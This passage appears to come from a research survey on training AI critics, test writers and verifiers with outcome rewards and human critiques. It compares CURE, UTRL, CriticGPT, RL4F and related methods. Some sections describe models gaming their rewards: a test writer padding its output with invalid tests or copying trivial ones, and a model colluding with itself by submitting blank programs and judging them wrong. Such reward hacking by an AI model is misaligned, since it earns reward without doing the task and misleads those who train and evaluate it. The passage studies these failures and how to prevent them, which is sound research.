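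If 70% of tests are correct, a = 0.365 and b = 0.091, then μ is about 0.42. With 16 tests, the bound guarantees only a 29% chance of ranking the right program first, while the exact chance under the same assumptions is above 99%. Both percentages rely on the proof's assumption of independence, which is optimistic. A program with a subtle bug may pass nearly every test, and a model that misreads the problem may repeat the mistake in many of its tests.

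### What CURE achieved

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 4,500 problems from CodeContests. The table shows results before and after training. For the last column, the model wrote 16 programs and 16 tests, and the tests were used to select one program.

| Benchmark | Correct tests | First program right | Selected program right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 27.8% → 73.3% | 36.4% → 47.5% | 51.7% → 60.2% |
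| CodeContests | 43.8% → 86.0% | 25.6% → 32.1% | 33.4% → 44.4% |
| Codeforces | 20.7% → 82.3% | 7.3% → 12.1% | 12.5% → 25.9% |

The first and last columns can both improve without better testing, because a model can raise its share of correct tests by choosing easier inputs, and selection also improves when the programs do. A cleaner comparison keeps the code writer fixed and changes only the tests. When GPT-4o-mini selected among its own programs, its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 48.3% with its own tests and 53.8% with tests from a 4-billion-parameter model trained by CURE. Tests from the same CURE model raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by only 1.8 points.

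Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, which gave 1 to any test that every correct program passed. With that reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of incorrect ones. With the reward derived from ranking, these rates fell to 36.5% and 9.1%. As expected from the example, tests were more permissive when the reward didn't penalize permissiveness, though the difference was moderate.

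The 4-billion-parameter model reasons at length before it answers, so its reward also depended on length. A useful test's reward was the median length of the useful tests minus its own length. This cut the average response to about 65% of its original length, but it also gave a negative reward to every useful test longer than the median, even though the stated aim was to keep positive rewards positive.

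The code writer and test writer train each other less directly than the term "co-evolving" suggests. The test writer learns from the programs' mistakes, but a program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes. Generated tests don't affect that reward, so they can influence the code writer only through the parameters the two roles share.

CURE needs no reference programs, but it does need the trusted tests. In their survey *LLM-Based Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) warn that a method that uses no reference code can still depend on reference supervision. The trusted tests also limit what the test writer can learn. If they miss a bug in a program, CURE counts the program as correct, so a generated test that exposes the bug gets no credit for it and may lose points.

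In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues used tests written by the trained 4-billion-parameter model as the only reward for training another code writer. The improvement was comparable to that from training with trusted tests. This stage needed no additional labels, but the test writer had already learned from trusted tests on other problems.

All this requires running a lot of code, with 256 runs per problem before the trusted tests. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to predict from the code alone whether a new test will run, cover more of the program and catch more planted bugs. The model's average F1 score was 0.69. This takes less computation than running the tests, but the predictions can be wrong.

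### Rewarding a test writer for catching bugs

*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) introduces UTRL, which trains separate code-writing and test-writing models against each other. Each problem comes with a reference program instead of trusted tests. The test writer produces a set of tests at once. UTRL discards any test that the reference program fails, then runs the rest on eight programs from the code writer. The test writer's main reward is the share of these programs that fail at least one remaining test. The code writer's reward is the share of remaining tests that its program passes.

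Scoring a set of tests as a whole encourages variety. Suppose nine wrong programs multiply the two largest numbers and a tenth multiplies the two numbers farthest from zero. In CURE, a test that exposes only the common bug earns nine points, while one that exposes only the rare bug earns one. In UTRL, a set that covers only the common bug catches nine of the ten programs, and adding a test for the rare bug catches the tenth.

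The main reward has a loophole, because discarded tests cost nothing. The test writer can add many tests with wrong expected outputs, and these tests become a problem later, when no reference program is available to remove them. Lee and colleagues therefore add a smaller reward for validity:

number of valid tests / max(number of tests, 12)

The minimum of 12 also prevents the model from earning full marks with only a few tests. Three valid tests earn 0.25, whereas dividing by the actual number of tests would give them full marks. In training without the minimum, the model collapsed to copying two or three basic tests from the problem statement.

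The table compares the rewards after 50 training steps. In the last column, the tests selected one of 32 programs written by Qwen3-8B.

| Reward | Valid tests | Selected program right |
|---|---|---|
| Validity only | 64.3% | 13.1% |
| Both (85% bug detection, 15% validity) | 57.2% | 13.8% |
| Bug detection only | 49.7% | 11.5% |

Rewarding the test writer for both validity and catching bugs worked best. At this stage of training, though, the reward for catching bugs added less than a point over rewarding validity alone when Qwen3-8B wrote the programs, and 1.3 points when Qwen3-4B did.

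Selecting programs with tests from a 4-billion-parameter model after full training raised the share of correct programs from 8.0% to 14.9%. Tests from the same model before training raised it to 9.8%, and tests from GPT-4.1 raised it to 13.3%. Trusted tests would have raised it to 20.3%, so the trained model's tests achieved a little over half of the possible improvement.

Lee and colleagues also compared UTRL with CURE, using the same starting model and the same number of training problems. Selecting programs with UTRL's tests gave a correct program for 14.1% of problems, compared with 9.7% for CURE's tests. But in this comparison, UTRL's test writer trained for only one round against a fixed code writer. UTRL's advantage must come from something other than training the code writer, such as the reward, the reference programs or writing tests as a set.

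The evidence that the contest itself helps is weaker. In the first round, the test writer's score for catching bugs leveled off at 0.626. Training the code writer against the tests lowered that score to 0.375, and further training of the test writer raised it to 0.447. Its tests also became better at selecting programs. However, the test writer's second round lasted 170 steps instead of 50 and used five times the learning rate. A third round brought no notable improvement. Continuing to train the test writer against the original code writer would show how much the new code writer contributed.

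The code writer clearly benefited. Its first programs were correct on 15.3% of problems, close to the 15.9% it reached with trusted tests as the reward. With fixed tests from GPT-4o as the reward, it stayed below 12%.

### Tests that fit one code writer

Both methods reward a test only for exposing bugs in the current programs. If none of these programs multiplies the two numbers farthest from zero, a test for that mistake gets no extra reward, even if another code writer makes it often. A high training reward can therefore mean that the test writer has learned to catch one model's usual mistakes.

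Liang and colleagues recommend freezing the test writer and trying it on new problems, independent collections of bugs, and code from other model families. UTRL passes a limited version of this check. When the programs came from GPT-4o, UTRL's tests selected a correct one for 16.9% of problems, compared with 15.6% for GPT-4.1's tests. *ATGen* (2025) takes its buggy programs from a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which produces new ones during training. This avoids fitting the test writer to a code writer trained alongside it, but may fit it to GPT-4o-mini instead.

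Training with reference programs can also make tests too strict. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a task calls for a sorted list but doesn't specify the order of tied items. A test that requires the reference program's order would reject correct programs that order ties differently. UTRL would count this test as valid and reward it for rejecting those programs.

### Tests as feedback for debugging

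A wrong expected output matters more when a solver uses the test to revise its program than when the test is used to choose among programs. A wrong test often fails every candidate, which leaves their ranking unchanged, but a solver trying to pass it may change code that was already right.

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that should return the next palindrome, a number that reads the same in both directions. The faulty version works for multiples of 10, so a test with the input 120 and the expected output 121 does not reveal the bug. The input 123 does, but the test writer must also work out that the correct output is 131.

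UTGen uses imitation to teach a model to write tests that expose errors. A model plants errors in a reference program and proposes test inputs. UTGen keeps the inputs for which the reference and faulty programs give different outputs, and takes the expected output from the reference program. The model then learns to write such tests from the problem and the faulty program alone. Unlike CURE and UTRL, UTGen doesn't use reinforcement learning, and it doesn't train the code writer.

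The table shows results with Qwen2.5-7B on 170 programs with subtle faults. The untrained model wrote the "prompted" tests when asked for a test that the program would fail. The last column shows how many programs were correct after three rounds of debugging.

| Tests | Input exposes the bug | Output is right | Both | Programs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 16.47% |
| Written without seeing the program | 26.27% | 57.25% | 13.53% | 17.06% |
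| Prompted | 39.80% | 40.78% | 14.71% | 24.12% |
| UTGen | 41.96% | 58.04% | 20.20% | 29.41% |

Asking for harder tests exposed more bugs but also produced more wrong expected outputs, so the share of useful tests barely rose. UTGen exposed more bugs and produced more correct outputs, but only a fifth of its tests both exposed a bug and gave the correct output. Debugging with poor tests can also be worse than debugging without tests. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, 32.94% of the programs were right after the model debugged them using its own comments, compared with 22.94% when it used tests written without seeing the program and 45.29% when it used UTGen's tests.

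The debugging procedure has two safeguards. For each input, the model predicts the output eight times and discards the test unless one answer gets more than half the votes. The solver then revises its program using one test, and the procedure keeps the revision only if the program passes more of the tests in the whole set. On a broader collection of 325 faulty programs, UTGen's success rate was 37.54% with both safeguards, 26.15% without the vote and 34.38% without the check on the revision. The vote mattered so much because inputs that expose bugs tend to have outputs that are hard to predict.

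### Verifiers for mathematical reasoning

Maths solutions cannot be run against tests the way code can, so researchers train a second model, or the same model in a second role, to judge them. *FABSVer* (2026) cites several studies in which models trained on final answers still judged their own wrong solutions to be correct.

*RL Tango* (2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter solver and a verifier of the same size in turns. The verifier labels each step of a solution correct or incorrect, then gives a verdict on the whole. Its reward depends on whether the final verdict agrees with the answer key, plus a smaller amount for following the format. Nobody labels the individual steps. The solver earns 1 for a right final answer, and for each of its K steps it receives 1/K or −1/K according to the verifier. The training algorithm converts these into separate advantages and combines them:

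(1 − α) × answer advantage + α × step advantage

With GRPO, the verifier's weight α falls from 0.1 to 0.001 during training. The verifier therefore has the most influence early on, and the solver has less opportunity later to learn steps that only raise the verifier's score.

The verifier at first learned to call every solution incorrect, because most early solutions were. *RL Tango* corrects this by weighting correct and incorrect solutions by one over the square root of their frequency. If 80 of 100 solutions are incorrect, each correct one counts twice as much as each incorrect one, which reduces the imbalance from 4:1 to 2:1.

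After 200 solver updates, average accuracy on five sets of competition problems was 46.1% with the verifier and 37.0% with GRPO alone. On one of these sets, the solver trained with the verifier matched the final accuracy of GRPO alone after 60 updates. Including the verifier's 40 warm-up updates and its one update for every three solver updates, the total was about 120 updates, compared with 200 for GRPO alone, plus the computation for writing the verdicts.

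The verifier also got better at finding faulty steps, even though the reward never covered individual steps. On ProcessBench, a set of solutions with labeled errors, it scored 43.9, compared with 32.6 for an instruction-tuned model of the same size and family.

A poor verifier can harm the solver's training. In a small experiment in *RL Tango*, models join the last letters of several words, a task in which a computer can check every step. With a fixed, untrained verifier, the solver made no progress for 20 training steps and finished below a solver trained without a verifier. With a fixed solver, the verifier improved and then leveled off. Like ECHO's fixed critic, the fixed verifier was untrained rather than outdated.

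Verifiers can also be too permissive. In an example from *$V_1$* (2026), a model scored 16 of its own programs and gave 12 of them the maximum score of 10, including one that was too slow. Like a test that every program passes, these scores could not help choose among the 12. Comparing programs in pairs worked better, raising the accuracy of the selected program from 66.06% to 73.33% with GPT-OSS-20B on CodeContests.

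### Collusion and agreement on a wrong answer

*V₁* then trains one model both to write programs and to compare them, and warns that in simple versions the two roles collude, gaining reward without becoming more capable. For example, on a problem it can't solve, a model could submit a blank program and earn a reward for correctly calling it wrong. *V₁* tries to prevent this through its choice of pairs and its reward. A verdict is rewarded only if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within 0.2 of the truth, so a noncommittal 0.5 earns nothing.

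Trusted information from outside limits collusion but doesn't rule it out. The table shows where each method gets it during training.

| Method | What it trains | Trusted source |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | One model as code writer and test writer | Tests |
| UTRL | Separate code writer and test writer | Reference programs |
| UTGen | Test writer | Reference programs |
| *ATGen* | Test writer | Reference programs and human-written tests |
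| *RL Tango* | Separate solver and verifier | Answer key |
| *$V_1$* | One model as code writer and verifier | Tests |
| CoVerRL | One model as solver and verifier | None |

Without such a source, training has to use agreement between programs and tests as a substitute for correctness. If most programs and most tests treat "largest product" as the product of the two largest numbers, those tests will accept the wrong programs and reject the correct ones. This error can't be detected from the table of results alone.

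*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how the problem grows during training. A common way to train without labels is to treat the model's most frequent answer as correct and reward answers that match it. Suppose the right answer is 15, and the model answers 12 three times, 15 once and gives six other wrong answers. The vote picks 12. Four of the ten rewards are then wrong, because the three 12s earn a reward and the 15 doesn't. The other six answers correctly earn nothing. Training then makes 12 more likely. Once all ten answers are 12, every reward is wrong, and because the rewards are all equal, they can't correct the model. Pan and colleagues call this the "consensus trap". In their test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%.

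CoVerRL adds a verifier that discards a question if it rejects most of the sampled solutions with the most popular answer. The verifier has no answer key either, so it learns to accept the most popular answer and reject the rarest. This can work because popular answers are right more often than rare ones, even if many individual labels are wrong. Rewards stayed more than 90% accurate, and three models' first attempts were 2.7 to 3.8 points more accurate than with voting alone.

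The method is likely to be weakest where the most common answer is usually wrong, because the verifier then learns to accept the solver's mistakes. The results on AIME24 are consistent with this. After training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 9.8% of the problems on its first attempt and judged 48.9% of its solutions correctly. It would have judged about 90% correctly by rejecting every solution. These figures imply that it accepted at least 45% of its wrong solutions. *Sci-CoE* (2026) tries a compromise for science questions. It first anchors the solver and verifier to a small amount of labeled data, then trains them together without it.

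## How do these critics compare with critics trained on human critiques?

People can also supervise a critic's training by writing critiques for it to imitate, rating critiques that a model has written, or planting errors in answers so that raters know what a good critique should find. This supervision also works for tasks that no test can check. It is still unclear which kind of critic helps a solver more, because researchers have rarely trained both under the same conditions.

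### Imitating human critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues studied summaries that answer a question about a passage. Paid labelers wrote critiques of a model's summaries, marked which model-written critiques were helpful, and wrote improved summaries. In one example, the question was about the setting of a story in which a king called Steve does all the work himself. The summary described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. One model learned all of these tasks by imitation, so it both wrote summaries and critiqued them.

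The critiques were mainly meant to help people. Labelers who saw up to eight of them found about 50% more flaws than labelers who worked alone. In deliberately misleading summaries, labelers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The model's critiques were still helpful less often than human ones.

The critiques helped the solver less. When the model revised its own summaries, revisions guided by a critique were better than unaided ones only if the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. Choosing the best of eight unaided revisions seemed to work even better, so the critiques may not have been worth the extra computation.

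Imitation also limits what a critic can learn. Saunders and colleagues note that their model was unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. Its critiques also left out some of what it could detect. Its yes-or-no judgments of whether a summary had flaws were better for choosing between two of its summaries than its written critiques were, even though people checked the critiques. This gap didn't shrink in larger models.

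*Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) looked for cheaper human critiques on the internet. It fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 examples, most of them replies to answers on Stack Exchange and Reddit. It added 1,317 critiques by expert annotators, who could see a correct answer. These cost at least $10,500, at a quoted price of $8 each. The two sources differ in tone. For example, one forum user called an answer about Internet Explorer obviously wrong, while an annotator patiently explained that a recipe said "baking power" where it needed baking soda.

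Wang and colleagues filtered out bad forum critiques using keywords and votes, and by checking whether the author had edited the answer after the comment. Such an edit is a crude outcome signal, because it suggests that the comment had an effect but doesn't show that the answer improved.

Human raters preferred Shepherd's feedback to that of ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) in 49.6% of comparisons, a tie. Shepherd received more top ratings than ChatGPT but also gave more wrong verdicts. In one example, the reference answer was only that frogs eat insects, but the answer being critiqued added that some species also eat fruit and vegetables. Shepherd correctly rejected that answer, then proposed a worse one in which some species live mainly on plants. Raters had to give at least 4 out of 7 to any feedback with a correct verdict, so a critique like this could score reasonably well while making the solver's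 answer worse.

### Rating critiques of planted bugs

OpenAI's CriticGPT learned mostly from people's ratings of critiques (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). A contractor first inserted a subtle bug into a program written by ChatGPT and described it as a code reviewer would. Contractors tried to insert bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description. They rated whether each critique caught the bug, missed anything serious, or contained trivial or invented problems, and they also rated its overall quality.

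A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and PPO trained the critic to write critiques with high predicted ratings. Outcome-based training uses the same kind of algorithm, but here the reward is a prediction of how a person would rate the critique, and no solver revises anything.

The planted bugs mattered because raters often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests on both planted and natural bugs.

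On bugs that ChatGPT had introduced itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human contractors' critiques in 63% of comparisons. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. CriticGPT also caught more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. By a rough extrapolation, a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training computation to catch as many bugs.

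### More bugs found, more bugs invented

CriticGPT finds more bugs when it makes more comments, but it also invents more. Suppose each comment has a 30% chance of identifying the real bug and a 20% chance of describing one that doesn't exist. A critique with two comments finds the bug 51% of the time and contains an invented one 36% of the time. With five comments, these figures rise to 83% and 67%.

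One of CriticGPT's critiques contains a serious finding and a doubtful one. The task was to write a function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". The program checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have accepted files in a folder called "/safedir_private". CriticGPT identified this security hole, but it also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else.

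McAleese and colleagues control the balance when the critic is used. The critic has to quote a passage of the program and comment on it, then quote another, and a search keeps the most promising versions. It produces 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus produces longer critiques that find more bugs but also raise more false alarms. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques achieved a better balance between bugs found and false alarms than the model could alone at any setting.

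McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance is best for training a solver, because finding out would take a separate training run for each setting. Rewarding the critic for the solver's results avoids this problem for the solver used in training. An extra comment raises the critic's expected reward only if it fixes more programs than it breaks, so the critic can learn how cautious to be. CTRL's feedback breaks few programs, which is consistent with this. But the right balance for one solver may be wrong for a better one, or for a person who has to read all the comments.

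### The closest matched comparison

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, trained the same critic first on example critiques and then on the solver's results. The critic had 770 million parameters, and the solver was a frozen GPT-3, more than 200 times larger. The experiment covered three tasks:

- In planning, the solver repaired a list of steps for an everyday goal, such as riding a bus. People had written the example critiques, but there were only 253 training examples.
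- In summarization, the critic learned from 14,230 of the human critiques that Saunders and colleagues had collected.
- In alphabetization, the solver sorted a list of words. A program introduced mistakes into sorted lists and wrote the critiques, such as "The word mug is missing", for 40,000 examples.

In the second stage, PPO rewarded the critic for how closely GPT-3's revision matched a reference answer. For planning and summarization, the measure was the average of three ROUGE scores, which count shared words and word sequences. The table shows this average for those two tasks and, for alphabetization, the share of lists sorted perfectly. In the first row, GPT-3 received only the instruction "Improve the answer." In the last row, it received the critiques supplied with the test data.

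| Feedback | Planning | Summarization | Alphabetization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic instruction | 10.7 | 50.4 | 65.9% |
| Critic trained by imitation | 12.8 | 50.1 | 38.9% |
| Same critic after outcome training | 14.8 | 52.0 | 66.1% |
| Supplied critiques | 28.9 | 54.8 | 75.9% |

The outcome reward helped on all three tasks, but the largest gain, 27 points in alphabetization, doesn't show how the critic compares with one trained on human critiques, because the critic for that task had first learned to imitate critiques written by a program. Most of the gain made up for harm the imitation critic had done. GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly before any feedback, but only 38.9% after feedback from the imitation critic. In one example, the list was already in order, but the critic claimed that the word "melted" was in the wrong place, and GPT-3 moved it. After outcome training, the critic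 correctly reported that the list was sorted. With the outcome-trained critic, GPT-3 sorted only two more lists per thousand correctly than it did with the generic instruction.

On the tasks with human-written critiques, outcome training added about 2 points to the imitation critic's score. This closed an eighth of the gap between the imitation critic and the human critiques in planning, and about two-fifths in summarization. Human critiques were still much better feedback than the small critic's, especially in planning. The remaining gap may be due more to the critic's size and the small number of examples than to the training signal. In planning, larger critics did better than smaller ones after outcome training, but not after imitation alone.

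The comparison measures what an outcome reward adds to training on human critiques. It can't show whether the reward could replace them, because Akyürek and colleagues didn't train a critic on outcomes alone. The second stage also gave the critic more training and access to reference answers, so some of the gain could have come from either of these.

ROUGE is also a weak measure of whether a plan makes sense. For the bus trip, the trained critic correctly pointed out that one has to be at the bus stop before riding the bus. GPT-3 added "walk to the bus stop" but put it after the bus ride. The new plan makes no sense, but the added words could still raise its score if the reference plan mentions a bus stop.

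### Human critiques and current models

Later comparisons of outcome training with fine-tuning don't include critics trained on human critiques. The fine-tuned critics in CTRL and Critique-RL imitated model-written critiques, and human critiques might have been better or worse training data.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, provide newer evidence on human critiques, though without an outcome reward. They train an evaluator that reads two answers to the same question, writes a critique comparing them and picks the better one. They use 60,000 pairs of answers with a known preference, 12,000 of which also have human critiques.

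Li and colleagues call the known preference the "outcome", but rewarding the evaluator for the right choice is a verdict reward. With only two options, the evaluator can often choose correctly for bad reasons. EnGRICH therefore uses the human critiques to train a second model that lists the points a good critique of a given pair should cover. This model can then write such lists for the 48,000 pairs without human critiques. A verifier marks each point as covered, missing or misstated. If m points are covered, u are missing and e are misstated, the critique scores

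q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A misstated point lowers a critique's score, q, more than a missing one. The evaluator's reward is 0 for a wrong choice and 1 + 0.5q for a right one. For example, if the evaluator chooses correctly and its critique covers three points, misses one and misstates one, q is 6/9 and the reward is about 1.33.

The table shows average accuracy on seven tests of whether an evaluator picks the better answer.

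| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating 12,000 human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Rewarding correct choices | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Imitating human critiques made the smaller model slightly worse, while using them to build a reward improved both models. Human critiques may therefore be more useful as a standard for judging a model's own critiques than as text to copy. But some of the improvement may come from Qwen3.7-Max, a larger model that turned the human critiques into lists of points and labeled the verifier's training examples. Li and colleagues found that results improved with more human critiques, but the version with none also lacked Qwen3.7-Max's labels.

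Li and colleagues also tested whether the critiques helped a solver, using Qwen3-32B and Ministral3-14B on maths, programming and general questions. The solver wrote eight answers to each question. The evaluator used nine comparisons to choose two of them and wrote a critique of the pair. The solver then edited the two answers into a final one. EnGRICH's evaluator led to larger gains than evaluators trained in other ways. Li and colleagues highlight improvements of 6.40, 6.10 and 3.85 points over a single direct answer.

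These gains may not come from the critiques alone. The procedure uses 19 generations where the direct answer uses one, and choosing the best of eight answers would probably help even without a critique. Each evaluator also chose its own pair of answers, so EnGRICH's advantage over the others could come from better choices rather than better feedback. Giving every evaluator the same two answers to critique would show whether EnGRICH's feedback is better.

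None of this work compares the two kinds of critic in a controlled way on current models. A controlled comparison would need two critics that start from the same model and advise the same solver, with one trained on human critiques or ratings and the other trained only on the solver's success. Kim and colleagues' comparison on writing tasks is the closest, but it used ratings from a model judge, not humans.

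### Cost, coverage and blind spots

At 50 minutes each, a thousand human critiques would take more than 800 hours to produce, so people could not have supplied the million or so that CTRL's training required. But human critiques can be reused. Akyürek and colleagues trained on critiques from Saunders and colleagues' project, and Li and colleagues took theirs from an existing public dataset. An outcome reward has to be computed anew for every critique, though it can adjust as the solver's mistakes change.

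People can also judge work that has no answer key. CriticGPT's training on code carried over to some extent to other tasks. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training examples that one person had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people rechecked flawless-rated answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of them. Part of the difference comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. For tasks without an answer key, an outcome reward needs a model judge or a reference text, which brings back some of the problems of rating.

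The two signals also direct a critic toward different errors. A test-based reward would give no credit for finding the "/safedir" hole unless one of the tests tried a folder with a similar name, whereas a human rater can reward the finding immediately. On the other hand, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that occur in real programs but that contractors had rarely planted. The bugs people thought of had been easier to train on than the full range that models make.

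Human-supervised critics also have limits on hard competition problems. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors one program that passed all tests and one that failed, and 20 minutes to tell them apart without running the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized model did not significantly improve their performance, because the critic couldn't find the bugs either. CTRL's critic helped a solver on this type of problem. The two studies differ too much in readers, models and tasks for a direct comparison, but running the tests provides a training signal on problems where human ratings become unreliable.

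A human rating doesn't reward a critique for being usable by the solver, and it can reward a convincing description of a bug that doesn't exist. Even on summaries, Saunders and colleagues' labelers agreed on which critique was better only about 75% of the time. An outcome reward instead fails to penalize harmless false alarms or to credit correct warnings that the solver ignores.

### Using both signals

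The usual way to combine the two signals is to train a critic first on human critiques and then on whether its feedback improves another model's output, as in *RL4F*. Akyürek and colleagues found that most critiques stayed readable after the second stage. But many critiques of summaries were repetitive or only asked for a better answer, which suggests that the critic lost some of what it had learned from the human examples.

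EnGRICH's formula could be adapted to keep both signals throughout training. A developer could give a critique a reward of 0 if the revision fails and 1 + 0.5q if it passes, where q measures how well the critique covers the points a person would raise. A high q could then never make up for a failed revision. It would also provide a training signal when every revision in a group passes and the outcome reward alone would provide none. If half of the critiques in such a group had a q of 0.8 and the rest 0.4, their rewards would be 1.4 and 1.2, and training would favor the critiques with better coverage. Li and colleagues use this effect for evaluators, but they don't test it with a solver's success as the condition.

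## Does the skill carry over to unfamiliar and stronger solvers?

Training a critic requires running the solver after every critique, which costs a lot when the solver is expensive to run. Asawa and colleagues estimate that training an advisor with a frontier model on 200 tasks would take 32,000 calls to that model and cost thousands of dollars. They trained with cheap solvers instead and swapped in frontier models afterwards. In most tests the advice still helped the new solver, though usually less than it helped the original one. Transfer to a new kind of task is less certain, and in one case a new solver on a new task did worse with a trained critic than with none.

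### New solvers on familiar tasks

Xie and colleagues trained CTRL's critic with Qwen2.5-Coder and then gave its critiques to GPT-4o, which by itself solves more than twice as many CodeContests problems as Qwen2.5-Coder. One round of feedback raised GPT-4o's success rate from 20.61% to 23.03%, and five rounds raised it to 25.45%. In the first round, GPT-4o fixed 41 programs and broke 21 in 825 attempts. With the untrained critic, its success rate fell slightly, to 20.24%, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the improvement.

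On LiveCodeBench, however, the trained critic helped GPT-4o less than the untrained model it had started from. The trained critic raised GPT-4o's success rate from 32.32% to 33.39%, while the untrained model raised it to 35.36%. The table shows each solver's success rate after one round with the trained critic minus its rate with the untrained critic, in percentage points.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Coder (used in training) | GPT-4o (new) |
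|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | +3.40 | +2.79 |
| LiveCodeBench | +1.07 | −1.97 |
| MBPP+ | +1.01 | +1.16 |

On two of the three tests, training the critic helped the new solver, GPT-4o, about as much as it helped the original solver, Qwen2.5-Coder. On the third, LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o produced 11 fewer correct programs in 560 attempts. That difference could be chance, but it came mostly from fewer repairs. Training the critic raised the share of programs Qwen2.5-Coder fixed on this test from 2.50% to 3.39% and lowered GPT-4o's share from 3.93% to 2.14%. CTRL's critic often led Qwen2.5-Coder to rewrite a program, which may be poor advice for a solver whose draft needs only a small correction. This explanation is a guess, because Xie and colleagues don't report how much GPT-4o rewrote.

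Critique-RL's critic helped a much larger solver less than it helped its original one. Xi and colleagues paired the 7-billion-parameter critic with Qwen2.5-72B, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 79.14% to 80.34%, or six more problems out of 500. A critic trained only by imitation added just 0.06 points. With its original 7B solver, the Critique-RL critic had added 12.66 points on the full MATH test.

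The larger solver improved less, partly because it had fewer errors to fix. But the critic also removed a smaller share of those errors, 6% compared with 23% for the small solver, after subtracting correct answers that became wrong. The larger solver's errors may have been harder for a 7B critic to explain. Xi and colleagues had also fine-tuned the small solver to follow critiques, but they don't mention doing the same for the large one.

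The critic trained with reinforcement learning also helped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, raising its accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.60% to 86.60%. The imitation critic raised it to 85.60%, so half of the gain didn't depend on reinforcement learning.

In the broadest test of new solvers, Polezhaev and colleagues trained Caddie's critics with Qwen3-4B and used them with three larger models on MuSiQue. The "prompted" critic is the same 4B model without critic training.

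| Solver | Retrieval | No critic | Prompted critic | Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Supplied passages | 28.44% | 34.75% | 41.63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Supplied passages | 46.63% | 45.31% | 55.94% |
| Kimi K3 | Supplied passages | 38.56% | 34.44% | 51.00% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Wikipedia search | 19.94% | 20.50% | 20.75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Wikipedia search | 26.69% | 23.69% | 27.50% |
| Kimi K3 | Wikipedia search | 20.06% | 19.75% | 26.25% |

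With supplied passages, the critic added 9.31 to 13.19 points, about half or less of the 25.31 points it added for Qwen3-4B. With Wikipedia search, it added 0.81 to 6.19 points, compared with 10.75 for Qwen3-4B. Two of the search gains were 0.81 points, well within the standard errors of more than 2 points, so only Kimi K3 clearly benefited from the critic when using search.

The critic's training mattered more than its size. Kimi K3's success rate with supplied passages fell from 38.56% to 30.19% when it served as its own untrained critic, but rose to 51.00% with the trained 4B critic. A model can therefore benefit from the advice of a critic that is much worse at the task.

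Asawa and colleagues trained their advisors with cheaper models, such as GPT-4o mini for translation and reviews. The advisors also helped stronger models, including some from other companies.

| Measure | New solver | Alone | With advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, accuracy | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Translation score | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Translation score | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
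| Steps per software issue | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| Steps per software issue | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Reward for review length | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.433 | 0.836 |

The advisor reduced the number of steps without lowering the share of software issues solved. Gemini 3 Pro took 17% fewer steps with the advisor. The paper's abstract gives 24.6%, but that figure matches the reduction for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the solver used in training.

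Asawa and colleagues expect an advisor to help its original solver most. The translation results fit this expectation. The original solver, GPT-4o mini, gained 12.7 points, while the new solvers gained 1.6 and 4.9. GPT-5 had less to learn because its unaided score was already slightly above what GPT-4o mini reached with the advisor. But in the tax test, GPT-5.2 gained 18.4 points and the original solver gained 12.0. With 25 test cases, that difference is less than two cases on average.

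### New tasks

Critique-RL's critic helped its original solver on two maths tests that the critic hadn't trained on, but by very different amounts. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the 7B solver's accuracy rose from 80.3% to 89.7%, compared with 83.0% with the imitation critic. On TheoremQA, which covers theorems in maths, physics, engineering and finance, it rose from 19.4% to 21.4%, compared with 20.5% with the imitation critic. SVAMP closely resembles the grade-school problems in the critic's training data, while TheoremQA requires knowledge that those problems don't cover.

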